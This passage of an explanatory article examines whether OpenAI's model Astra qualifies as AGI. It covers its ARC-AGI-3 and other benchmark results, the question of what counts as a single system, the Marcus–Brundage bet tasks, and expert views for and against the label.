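This is consistent with the foundation's definition, which requires a system to be able to acquire *any* human skill. Learning 55 puzzle games quickly is evidence for that ability, but the games are all of one kind. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, likewise told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 tests one very specific part of AGI.

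### Astra and the other proposed tests

The AGI Society compared the published evidence on Astra with a much longer list of tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest success, because Astra took it directly, an outside body ran it, and its result can be compared with people's results.

For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain by the way they built it. Earlier models are an imperfect guide to Astra, since a new model can be worse at some things. TNW notes that Astra did worse than Sol on one benchmark weighted by economic value, on banking support and on scientific programming.

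Other proposals require a body. In the Coffee Test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. OpenAI's launch results for Astra cover computer use, office work, programming, science, security and abstract puzzles, but not robotics.

Tests of useful work gave mixed results. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. Neither benchmark has a threshold for general intelligence. Nilsson's employment test would measure the share of jobs Astra can do, but nobody has run it on Astra. The closest substitute is the Remote Labor Index, where Astra passed about a fifth of the freelance projects.

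Astra did not lead on every test OpenAI published. It scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, compared with 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, it scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its breadth on such tests would have trouble denying the label to Fable 5.1 or Sol. The case for treating Astra as the first AGI depends much more on its jump in score on ARC-AGI-3.

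### What counts as one system

Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the famous mathematical question of whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra translated it into a form that a computer could check.

The AGI Society pointed out that an ability shown by several AI systems together is not necessarily an ability of Astra. The proof shows what OpenAI could do with its models. It is evidence that Astra is skilled at formalising and checking mathematics, but not that Astra can discover such a proof.

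If a tester could combine the best results of different models, any company with enough specialist models could claim to have a general system. Metaculus tried to prevent this in 2020 by requiring a "unified" system.

With the same weights, Astra scored from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on the harness and reasoning effort, so the weights alone are not enough to define one system. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools.

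A tester can reasonably count a model, its memory and its tools as one system, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, but then has to use the same combination for every test. If a company uses one harness for games and another for programming, and changes the effort setting each time, its table of best scores may not describe any single product that people can use.

### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

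Gary Marcus replied to Huang's post within hours. He complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, and pointed to his list of tasks with Miles Brundage. The list comes from a bet they made in December 2024, shortly after Brundage left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, give ten tasks:

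1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about the characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description.
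7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
10. Convert mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the bet would not depend on advances in robotics.

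Their rule on what counts as one system is fairly loose. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but people may adapt a system to each task using about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A panel of judges decides what qualifies, and may also consider how general the systems are.

Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability and four as close to the limits of the most capable people. These appear to be tasks 1 to 4, 5 and 6, and 7 to 10 respectively. A system that could do all the ordinary and expert tasks would pass six. To pass eight, it would also have to do two of the hardest four, and hardly any human could meet that standard.

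A reader raised this objection under the original post, arguing that tasks 7, 8 and 9 nearly require superintelligence. The consultancy Forrester repeated it in September 2026 and accused Marcus of shifting the debate from the definition he had developed with Hendrycks and colleagues to a harder list. That accusation is unfair, because the bet came ten months before the definition. The objection about difficulty is sound if people use the list to show that AGI has not arrived. Marcus and Brundage claimed only that passing eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, which leaves open whether a general system could fail.

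The published results are relevant to only a few of the tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 games resemble the fourth task, but they are simple turn-based puzzles, and the task covers almost any video game. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth. A proposed test for that task requires a system to convert the proofs in 20 papers from different areas without a single failure. The internal model's discovery might help with the ninth, if the judges accept mathematics as science and allow a second model.

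### Whether AGI has arrived

Some people who think AGI is here see Astra as a better AGI than its predecessors but not the first. Blaise Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI's arrival to the early language models. He told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, because predicting text requires a great deal of knowledge about the world. Musser notes that human abilities are more separate, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music.

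Forrester also accepts the label and calls Astra "just barely competent". In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It judges that Astra builds tools well, collaborates poorly and can learn only within a single session. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria beforehand, but its first stage of AGI only requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, which is close to the usual description of narrow AI.

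The sceptics give different reasons for doubting that Astra is AGI. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Walsh is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He was responding to the idea that Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities, which a single failure would disprove. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, also does not believe that Astra is AGI, but her reason is that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by.

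A preprint from June 2026 shows how much depends on the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes one typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and applies several kinds of definition to it:

| Basis of the definition | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | AGI, if the tasks are broad enough |
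| Ability to replace paid workers | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| DeepMind's levels | Emerging, below Competent AGI |
| A full profile of human mental abilities | Not AGI |
| Efficiency at learning new tasks | Not AGI |
| Rejection of any single threshold | No verdict |

Comparing a system with a "well-educated adult" can give opposite answers. The system may beat such a person at many tasks, as the first definition requires, but fall far short on memory, which the definition based on mental abilities also covers. One person chose the preprint's definitions and did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Some of that evidence is now out of date. The "not AGI" verdict on learning efficiency relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, where Astra scores 95%.

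Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had argued in 2025 that researchers should stop treating AGI as their main goal. Sharing the term makes people seem to agree on a goal when they do not, and it hides value judgements about which abilities matter. It also lets developers put off deciding what a tool is for, because a "general" tool is supposedly for everything. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommended pursuing several specific goals and involving more disciplines and communities in choosing them. They doubted that the ARC tests would help, since any prominent benchmark encourages a race for the top score.

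The events of September fit the first part of this argument well. Brockman, Huang, Forrester and ARC Prize all used the term AGI, but the two that defined it meant different things. The measurements would be just as useful without the word, because a customer or a regulator can learn from Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores without deciding whether Astra is AGI. But people would still need a way to describe how wide a system's abilities are, and most of the disputes over tasks and baselines would continue under the new term.

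Shortly before Brockman's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed with Altman's description but said that the term is "not so meaningless to OpenAI" and that the company needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money.
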